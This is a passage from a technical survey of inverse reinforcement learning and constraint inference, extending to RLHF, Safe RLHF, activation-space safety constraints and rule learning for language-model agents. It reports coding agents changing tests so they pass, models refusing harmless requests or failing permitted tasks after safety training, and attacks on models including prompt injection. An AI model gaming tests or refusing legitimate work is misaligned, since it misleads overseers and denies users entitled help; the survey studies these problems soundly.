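Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer an expert's mistakes and goals together without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

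For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a learner then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Demonstrations in more environments reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they don't necessarily help here, because the planner may behave strangely in every environment.

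The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They point out three very simple explanations of any policy:

- The person has no preferences and acts as they do regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
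- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they actually take, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that specifies a planner and reward that explain the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce that policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations above consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so each is close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans against their own wants, because reversing the signs of the planner and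 the reward takes almost no code.

The argument relies on a conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, so it isn't a complete proof. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence such as disagreements between cultures about why people act as they do. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that the result fails in a language designed to give the right explanation a short name. But nobody knows how to design that language without already knowing the right explanation.

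Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake. These judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. If researchers could write down a few of these *normative assumptions*, a learner might be able to infer the rest from data.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes several attempts by other researchers to supply such assumptions. Some build known human tendencies into the model, such as giving extra weight to immediate rewards or avoiding risk. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner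 from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, and concluded that this poses serious practical difficulties.

These attempts all add assumptions, so they don't contradict the theorem. They suggest that a partly correct model of human error is worth having. The theorem also matters less to someone who only wants a controller, because cloning requires only the policy, and all the explanations of a policy predict the same behavior.

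### How wrong the model of the expert can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse this for a learner with unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

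A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error in that assumption. The *Boltzmann-rational* model instead gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the expert takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. A learner with this model finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real expert, in every state, takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, the learner tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. Under the same requirement, the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. If only the optimal policies must be right, it is more robust than the perfectly optimal model and less robust than the Boltzmann-rational one.

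This explains why IRL can cope with an expert who makes occasional mistakes on the two-path map, but not with one who is usually wrong. An expert who carelessly goes through a forbidden X on one trip in ten still makes the right choice most of the time. If X is harmless but the expert overlooks the short path on 8 trips out of 10, they usually take the worse route, and the Boltzmann-rational learner infers that the long path is better. More data would only strengthen that inference.

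The learner can also misjudge which options the expert had, for example by assuming that the expert chose between two paths when the expert thought there was only one. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Their theorem requires exactly the right optimal policies, so it did not establish whether a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct reward.

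*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines cases where the model of the expert is only approximately correct. To measure how far apart two rewards are, it first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. The remaining distance ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the reward. These are worst-case results, and the errors may be smaller if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features or the learner has other information about the reward.

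### How much it helps to know the reward

Constraint inference avoids part of this problem because the reward is given. The learner can no longer explain the expert's behaviour by inventing a reward for whatever the expert does. But it still has to guess how the expert plans, and at least three explanations of the long path remain:

- The expert maximises reward, and X is forbidden.
- The expert maximises reward but doesn't know the short path, and nothing is forbidden.
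- The expert minimises reward, and nothing is forbidden.

The third explanation fits the recordings because 9 is less than 10. We reject it as absurd because of what we know about people, not because of anything in the recordings. Knowing the reward therefore shifts the ambiguity from the reward to the constraint.

A wrong discount factor can create a false constraint in the same way. Suppose an expert can take a reward of 7 now or 10 in five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$, so the expert takes the 7. If the learner assumes a factor of 0.99, the later reward appears worth 9.5, and the learner infers that something on the way to it is forbidden. If the expert always maximises the discounted reward, any assumed factor above about 0.93 leads to this conclusion.

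An error in the known reward has the same effect. Suppose the designer forgot to include a toll on the short path, so its true return is 8 instead of 10. An expert who maximises the true return takes the long path, and the learner infers that X is banned. The learned ban remains even if the toll is later abolished. This may have happened in Jang and colleagues' navigation experiment, where other methods' constraints still contained part of the original task reward.

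The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose X is forbidden, the short path's true return is 10, and the designer, using an outdated map, estimates it at 6. Under the model, even an unconstrained expert would take the short path on only 4.7% of trips. This is below the 9.5% that Scobee and Sastry require, so their algorithm doesn't ban X. If someone later corrects the reward but keeps the list of constraints, the agent will drive through X.

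One partial safeguard is to record the expert where everything is known to be permitted, as Scobee and Sastry did to infer a reward for walking. If the known reward predicts the expert's behaviour well there, a detour elsewhere is better evidence of a constraint. If the expert regularly misses better routes even when nothing is forbidden, similar oversights are likely on other maps. This check still assumes that the expert plans the same way in both places.

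### Experts with different aims

When demonstrations come from several people, there may be no single correct reward to supply. One driver might want the fastest route and another the prettiest, but both obey the same speed limits. Treating them as one expert could make a difference in taste look like a mistake or a prohibition.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer the experts' preferences and their shared constraints together. The method is given the number of expert types, but not which type produced which demonstration. It first estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type, then fits a reward for each type by maximum-entropy IRL, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to it. Next, it adds forbidden states one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do, but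 evaluates each addition against the demonstrations of all types together. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

The test used a small grid with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. One type of expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. From ten demonstrations of each type, the method identified water as forbidden and recovered the main preferences. It also forbade some ordinary cells that neither type had any reason to visit. It gave water a negative reward as well as forbidding it, so it didn't fully separate the rule against entering water from a dislike of it.

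On a grid of 25 cells, the inferred constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method that assumes the reward is known and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. If a method marks each cell as either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.25 means about six wrong cells, and 0.027 means less than one on average.

Separating the two types of expert seems to explain little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues treated all the demonstrations as coming from a single type, their method's average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, with standard deviations above 0.03. Assuming two types did fit the demonstrations slightly but significantly better. The larger benefit may come from learning a reward from the data instead of using a supplied one, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

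### Results on a shared benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares four methods on the same demonstrations. The tasks are to control the five simulated robots that Hugessen and colleagues also used, and to drive a car on a motorway while staying below 40 m/s or at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The experts are programs trained to maximise the known reward under the true constraint, so they fit the assumptions of constraint inference much better than people would.

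All four methods use the known reward. The first is the GAIL variant that Anwar and colleagues also tested. The second trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the classifier as a constraint. The third is the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over possible constraints and requires the agent to satisfy constraints drawn from it, which makes the agent more cautious where the data leave the constraints uncertain.

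The table shows the share of trips with a violation, followed by the average reward earned before any violation.

| Task | GAIL variant | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0%, 3,480 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 |
| Four-legged robot | 0%, 7,210 | 0%, 12,000 | 0%, 8,550 | 2%, 13,700 |
| Balancing a pole | 100%, 0.85 | 58%, 5.73 | 73%, 1.02 | 39%, 6.64 |
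| Walker | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 84%, 141 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14%, −19.3 | 33%, −0.3 | 31%, 1.0 | 24%, −0.9 |
| Motorway, distance | 19%, −17.0 | 33%, 3.8 | 41%, 2.2 | 31%, 4.6 |

No method is best throughout. VICRL has the most consistent results, but its agent still breaks the constraint on more than half of the swimmer's trips. The GAIL variant has the fewest violations on the motorway, mainly because its car leaves the road much more often than the others and can't break the speed limit once it has. A low violation rate is therefore not very informative without the reward.

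Another experiment mixed in demonstrations that broke the constraint because the expert sometimes acted at random. As the share of these demonstrations rose from 20% to 50% to 80%, violations increased and rewards fell. The GAIL variant and the plain classifier deteriorated most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, though it also got much worse at 80%. The plain classifier also uses a Lagrange multiplier, so a multiplier alone doesn't provide robustness, and later tests by Hugessen and colleagues suggest that it isn't necessary either. These models handle random mistakes best, and the experiment doesn't include an expert who makes the same mistake every time.

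The methods performed well under random disturbances in the dynamics until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. Moderate noise even reduced violations for the plain classifier and the maximum-entropy method, because it led them to infer stricter constraints.

In four small grid worlds, where the true constraint is easy to see, most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's. But the constraints they inferred differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large, even when the method penalised large constraints. Yue and colleagues also found in their experiments that a good policy did not mean the inferred constraint was accurate.

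### Imitating the expert while pursuing the reward

A learner that knows the reward doesn't have to infer a constraint. In the constrained imitation method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, the agent maximises the known reward while staying close to the expert. Leaving out the entropy terms, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi(a|s)\big] \leq \delta$$

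where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrated states and actions. The quantity on the left of the inequality is the log loss of behaviour cloning, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps it near the tolerance $\delta$. If the fork were the only decision on the two-path map, a tolerance of 0.105 would allow the short path on at most 10% of trips, whether X is a school playground or just a street the expert has never noticed. The method doesn't need an optimal expert, but it also can't correct one.

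Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The marble must stay above a line and outside a circle. The learner had recordings of 40 human games. Over ten training runs, the trained agents committed 0.087 violations per game on average, compared with 1.54 for the method of Anwar and colleagues and 1.99 for reinforcement learning without constraints. They earned somewhat less reward, −13.5 compared with −11.9 and −11.3, respectively.

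Anwar and colleagues' method entered the circle more often than the agent that ignored the constraint, 1.02 times per game against 0.87. Some human players had gone left around the circle and others right. Papadopoulos and Vouros think the classifier blended the two routes into a path through the middle.

The violations by the paper's own method rose to 1.71 per game on the board with seven circles and two lines. The paper tested the competing methods only on the simpler board. It also didn't include a pure imitator, so the results don't show what the agent gained from knowing the reward. Every test game started from a position in the demonstrations, which favors a method that stays close to what the expert did.

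#### Penalising unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a second method, SafeQIL, which also guides the agent after it has strayed from the demonstrations. A discriminator estimates the probability that a state belongs to the expert's data. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is the logarithm of that probability, which is about −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. This encourages the agent to return to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state, so a high task reward is less likely to draw it away from familiar states.

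The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments with obstacles and hazards. A simple robot has to reach a goal in the first task and circle inside a boundary in the second. In the last two, a car has to press buttons or push a box. The learners had 40 demonstrations of each task by people using a keyboard. The table shows average reward and then average safety cost over three training runs. For the method of Anwar and colleagues, it shows whichever of two configurations had the lower safety cost.

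| Task | Human | No constraint | GAIL | SafeQIL | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 7.2, 45 | 5.3, 34 | −0.5, 43 | 21.9, 63 |
| Circle | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 11.9, 34 | 27.1, 29 | 8.2, 34 | 26.3, 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | 0.1, 98 | −3.8, 70 | −15.8, 146 | −14.1, 35 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | 0.8, 88 | −0.6, 57 | 1.2, 179 | −9.1, 56 |

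The human experts never broke a constraint, but every learner often did. SafeQIL reduced the cost on all four tasks by 30% to 93% compared with unconstrained training. VICRL had the lowest cost on three tasks, but on two of those its reward was much lower than SafeQIL's. On the box task, GAIL does best by Papadopoulos and Vouros's own criterion for trading reward against cost. Results also varied widely between runs. For example, SafeQIL's cost on the button task was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

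GAIL is a useful comparison because it doesn't use the task reward. It had about the same cost as Anwar and colleagues' method on the first two tasks and a much lower cost on the last two. With human demonstrators, then, inferring an explicit constraint didn't reliably produce a safer controller than plain imitation. These tests can't show whether the constraint would have been more useful on a new task.

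Constraint inference also depends on the learner, which must be able to find behaviour that would earn more than the expert's. In the box task, the people earned 7.5, while the best program trained without a constraint earned only 1.5. A classifier that separates the programs' behaviour from the people's may therefore mostly be detecting a lack of skill at pushing the box.

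## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, which is rarely true for a robot, but there is no reward. A program can check the answers to some mathematics problems, but for most requests developers have to learn from people what a good answer is.

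| What people provide | Closest counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Behaviour cloning | Exactly |
| Choices between two answers | IRL, followed by reinforcement learning | Loosely, because people judge answers instead of demonstrating them |
| Separate judgements of harm, with a limit | A constrained decision problem | Closely for training the policy, loosely for finding the constraint |

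### Copying answers or judging them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of the example answers, which is behaviour cloning with the same log loss. The usual worry about compounding errors applies less clearly here. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that interaction normally helps because the learner can practise recovering from its mistakes, but a language model can't delete what it has written. However, it can write a correction, and Sun and van der Schaar consider self-correction difficult to teach through imitation alone.

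Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. Annotators see two answers to a prompt $x$ and choose the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they do so with probability

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

so a reward gap of 2 means that they prefer the better answer 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model $r$ by maximum likelihood. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

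Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF as IRL, and it does infer a reward and then solve the forward problem. It also has a similar ambiguity, because only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. But RLHF learns from comparisons, which include the rejected answer, whereas a learner given demonstrations has to guess which alternatives the expert turned down. Annotators also don't need to be able to write a good answer themselves, so the model's answers can become better than any they could have demonstrated.

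Inferring a reward from example answers is closer to IRL in the original sense. In a version that Sun and van der Schaar describe, a discriminator learns to tell people's answers from the model's, much as in GAIL, and its output serves as the reward. They show that this method penalizes the model for writing answers that people would be unlikely to write, whereas fine-tuning penalizes it for giving a low probability to answers that people wrote.

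### What a reward model adds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the model's log probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, as the reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solutions. New answers sampled from the model can't add information about human preferences, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the same comparisons.

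In practice, RLHF usually does better. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this on a summarisation task, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser for both methods. They trained one version directly on the comparisons. For the other, they sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data varied.

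Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can then fit the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. They also scored summaries by how many words they share, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging a summary by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The reward model gave no advantage in this test. These are good tests, but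 they all concern summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

As with IRL in a single environment, any benefit has to come from an added assumption, in this case that the reward is simple.

### Safe RLHF

A single reward also combines helpfulness and harm into one score, so a harmful answer can score higher if it is helpful enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to treat harmlessness in RLHF as a constraint. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator who can give only one overall preference has to decide which matters more.

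Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked the answers once for each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

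The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. A separate cost model $C(x,y)$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. It minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term puts the answers in the right order. The other two place unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the cost a meaningful boundary that rankings alone could not provide.

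Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\leq\epsilon$$

During training, they kept a running estimate of the average cost and updated the Lagrange multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\epsilon\big)$$

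with a small step size $\alpha$. The multiplier rises while answers are too harmful on average and falls once they are safe enough.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. They lowered the limit $\epsilon$ from 0 to −3 after the first round. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

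Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should do about as well, so the adjustable multiplier's advantage probably comes from finding that weight and adapting it as the model changes.

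#### Labels instead of forgone reward

Once the cost model exists, the rest of Safe RLHF is an ordinary constrained problem. The constraint comes from annotators who label harmful answers as harmful, rather than from what an expert declined to do. The clear advantage over demonstrations is that annotators can judge behavior no expert had a reason to try. The earlier recordings couldn't show whether the quarry was forbidden, because no driver had a reason to go there, but an annotator who sees a car driving into it can mark that as unsafe. But someone has to produce the unsafe example first, which is acceptable for text on a screen but not for cars.

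The limit on the average cost is weak. Suppose nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth, a harmful one, has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability.

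*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training can produce a cost model that puts costs in the right order but gets their sizes wrong. If the harmful answer in the example had a true cost of 20, the true average would be 1.1, above the limit. A cost model that gives it 5 would still rank and classify every answer correctly. Li and colleagues argue that such underestimates are common because one violation often leads to others, which gives a few trajectories extremely high costs. They change the training loss to push the costs of unsafe examples further above zero. This makes the constraint more cautious, but the rankings and safety labels don't determine how far to push.

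Developers who deploy a model trained with Safe RLHF keep the policy and no longer need the cost model, but they can also keep the cost model and use it after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

### Constraints on a model's internal representations

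Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, also learn a constraint that stays in use after training. They start from the method of Lindner and colleagues, which permits mixtures of safe behaviours. In feature space, these mixtures form a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, each of which is a linear constraint.

Chen and colleagues look for such a region in a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A small extra layer turns the activations $h$ into features $f(h)$, and a text counts as safe if

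$$\phi_k\cdot f(h)\leq\xi_k\quad\text{for every face } k$$

Computing the mixtures directly would be infeasible with thousands of activations, so they train the faces as a classifier on texts labeled safe or unsafe. Safe texts have to lie inside every face, while an unsafe text only has to lie outside one. If the activations leave the region while the model is writing, the method looks for the smallest change that brings them back, and the model continues from there.

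Chen and colleagues' method needs unsafe examples, unlike Lindner and colleagues' method, and this weakens its connection to constraint inference. Its trained classifier also can't guarantee that everything it permits is safe. The method constrains the activations for a single text, not a policy's average behaviour.

They tested the method against nine attacks designed to make a model produce harmful answers, after training on examples from the three most effective attacks. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. However, Ministral often responded to attacks with incoherent text, so a failed attack did not always mean a sensible refusal.

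Another result raises doubts about the constraint itself. When Chen and colleagues used the learned region to reject requests outright, Ministral's exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the region must have excluded many harmless exam questions. This problem presumably didn't show up when they adjusted the activations instead, because small changes left most exam answers intact.

The faces are at least partly interpretable. Although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe", one face responded mainly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying. Protection improved little beyond 20 to 30 faces, and many faces were rarely active. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), training converged to two planes, so the number of faces is probably a poor measure of how many separate rules there are.

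### Where agents get their rules

Constraint inference in the strict sense would need a known reward and an expert who gives up some of that reward. There still seems to be very little such work on language models. The constraint learners that Zhang and colleagues and Shah and colleagues published in 2026 control simulated robots or work in small grids. For language-model agents that write code or operate other software, recent methods mostly get their rules from accidents or written policies.

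*AIR* (2026) writes a rule after each incident to block similar plans. In tests over three rounds of tasks, it ended with 9 rules for a coding agent, 11 for an agent acting in a physical environment and 6 for one that operates a computer. It added no rules in the third round, and incidents became much rarer.

*AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from coding agents' anomalous runs. One rule applies when a test has exposed a bug and the task is to fix the code. The agent should fix the code and run the test again, and it must not change the test to make it pass unless the task explicitly says that the test is wrong. Without this exception, the rule would stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Both methods can learn a rule only after an agent has done something wrong.

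*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) starts from a written security policy. A program checks each of the agent's actions against the policy, and training favours successful runs without violations over runs with violations. The tests involved *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. When training instead favoured the successful runs over failed runs without violations, the share was still 31.9%, so the improvement came mainly from the policy check, not from preference training in general.

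### Whether refusals reveal a rule

Example dialogues often include refusals, which look like promising data for constraint inference. An assistant that declines to explain how to pick a lock passes up an answer that would have scored higher for helpfulness, and a helpfulness model could serve as the known reward. The assistant may also state its reason, which recordings of a driver never include.

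Without a stated reason, though, the refusal doesn't show what was wrong with the request. The rule might concern locks, burglary or anything illegal, or the person who wrote the dialogue may not have known the answer. A second dialogue in which the assistant helps a trainee locksmith would rule out a general ban on explaining locks. A clone can fit the refusals without identifying the reason for them, because it only has to predict when a refusal comes next.

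Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied a harmless version of this problem. He trained a small language model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never told it about the ban. Fine-tuning on corrected recipes raised the share of ingredient lists without any of the five from 4% to 90%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 92%. But the models became less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use in the traditional dish. The model named at least one of them for 93% of dishes before training, 36% after fine-tuning and 14% after reinforcement learning.

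The models had learned something closer to "don't write *garlic*" than "don't cook with garlic". The training recipes fit both rules equally well. When asked to list what they avoided, the models named fewer than one in twenty of the banned ingredients on average. This alone doesn't prove they had only a habit, since a model's answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 88% accuracy.

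Such a habit can make an agent less useful. In Yu's experiments with travel tasks, the agent's success rate on jobs that required it to change something, such as making a reservation, fell from 64.3% to zero after training. Yu concludes that the policy check is most informative when the same action appears in both permitted and forbidden situations. If an action appears in training only where it is forbidden, an agent can fit the data equally well by following the rule or by avoiding the action altogether.

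Training a model on both situations doesn't always teach it to distinguish them. Agarwal also rewarded a model for avoiding the five ingredients in its own recipes and including them when describing a chef's. The two rewards pushed the probabilities of the same words in opposite directions, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere.

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Half of the training prompts included an explicit instruction to do so. Without the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned when to follow the instruction rather than how to recognize a question that has no answer.

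Existing models may not provide the contrasting examples a learner needs. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tried to teach a model to explain how its role affects its refusals, using roles such as an assistant for a children's homework club or for a sex education teacher. The role rarely turned an answer into a refusal, so the explainer never learned to predict that change.

In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model's explanations to match its behaviour raised the explanations' accuracy on refusals from 36% to 92%, while the share of harmless requests it refused stayed at 3%. Training the behaviour to match the explanations instead raised that share from 1% to 10%.

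Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have a similar shortage of examples of refusal, since most recordings show completed tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) generates them automatically. The simulated robot begins the task, approaches the objects, and returns to a safe position before doing anything dangerous. Each unsafe scenario has a safe counterpart, so the training data can show the robot both when to finish a task and when to stop.

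## When each method is the right tool

Most of the choice between these methods follows from a few facts about the job, which someone can usually establish before training anything.

### Questions to ask before choosing

The right method depends on whether the task, the reward or the machine will change after training. If none of them will, a policy is enough. If the destinations change but the expert's preferences don't, it is better to learn a reward. If only the prohibitions stay the same, it is better to learn a constraint. A new machine is the hardest case, because a constraint learned from one vehicle depends on that vehicle's braking distance. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests learning constraints from features that don't depend on the machine's dynamics. For vehicles, one could try the gap ahead divided by the vehicle's own stopping distance,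 which must stay above 1 for both a sports car and a lorry.

Constraint inference usually needs a known reward. A simple way to test whether that reward is good enough is to train a policy on it in a simulator, without any constraint. If the policy earns more than the expert by doing things the expert avoids, there may be a constraint to infer. If it earns less, as in the box-pushing task where people outscored the unconstrained program, the comparison gives no evidence that the expert gave up reward to respect a constraint.

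The choice of method also depends on whether the learner should match the expert, as in imitation, or outperform it. To outperform the expert, a learner needs a reward to maximise, and to do so safely it also needs a constraint, either from the recordings or from another source.

Sometimes a regulator or safety engineer must be able to inspect the rule. A cloned policy contains no explicit rule, and a neural network that scores states is hardly more readable. Chou and colleagues argue that constraints can be easier to interpret than cost functions. The most readable constraint is a formula with one unknown number, such as the position of a boundary, which an engineer can compare with a floor plan. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could recover that number for four simulated robots, using one recorded trajectory for each. Their method was given the form of the limit but not its value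 or the robot's dynamics. It found the quadcopter's limit exactly and placed the two-legged runner's boundary at −2.98 instead of −3. For a four-legged robot it found −2.05 instead of −3, which closes off almost a unit of permitted ground.

Finally, the choice depends on whether the learner can try things out, and where. With a simulator, every method is available. With only the real machine, the learner needs protection before exploring. With recordings alone, cloning and a few constraint learners still work. Zhang and colleagues compared imitation with constraint learning in four mazes. In two of them, a planner using their learned constraint reached the goal from about 18 of 20 starting points, while an imitation policy reached it from 5 in one maze and 7 in the other. But in one of those two mazes, the imitation policy spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 8.5% for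 the planner.

### A fixed task with many demonstrations

Suppose an operator at a parcel depot sends each parcel down one of six chutes, and the company has recordings of 10,000 shifts. The depot and its rules will stay the same. Imitation is the best choice here, because cloning needs neither a reward nor a simulator. If the operator is consistent and their policy is among 1,000 candidates, the bound of Foster and colleagues implies that the clone loses less than 1% of the achievable reward, with 95% probability. Inferring a reward or a constraint would take more work and lead to much the same behaviour.

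A new chute would reverse this choice, since no recording shows when to use it. If the operator often presses the wrong button, the company should have someone correct the program's own decisions, as in DAgger. If one misdirected parcel could start a fire, the company should add a filter, because even a clone of a perfectly safe expert can break the rules, as one did in Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment.

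### An aim that is hard to write down

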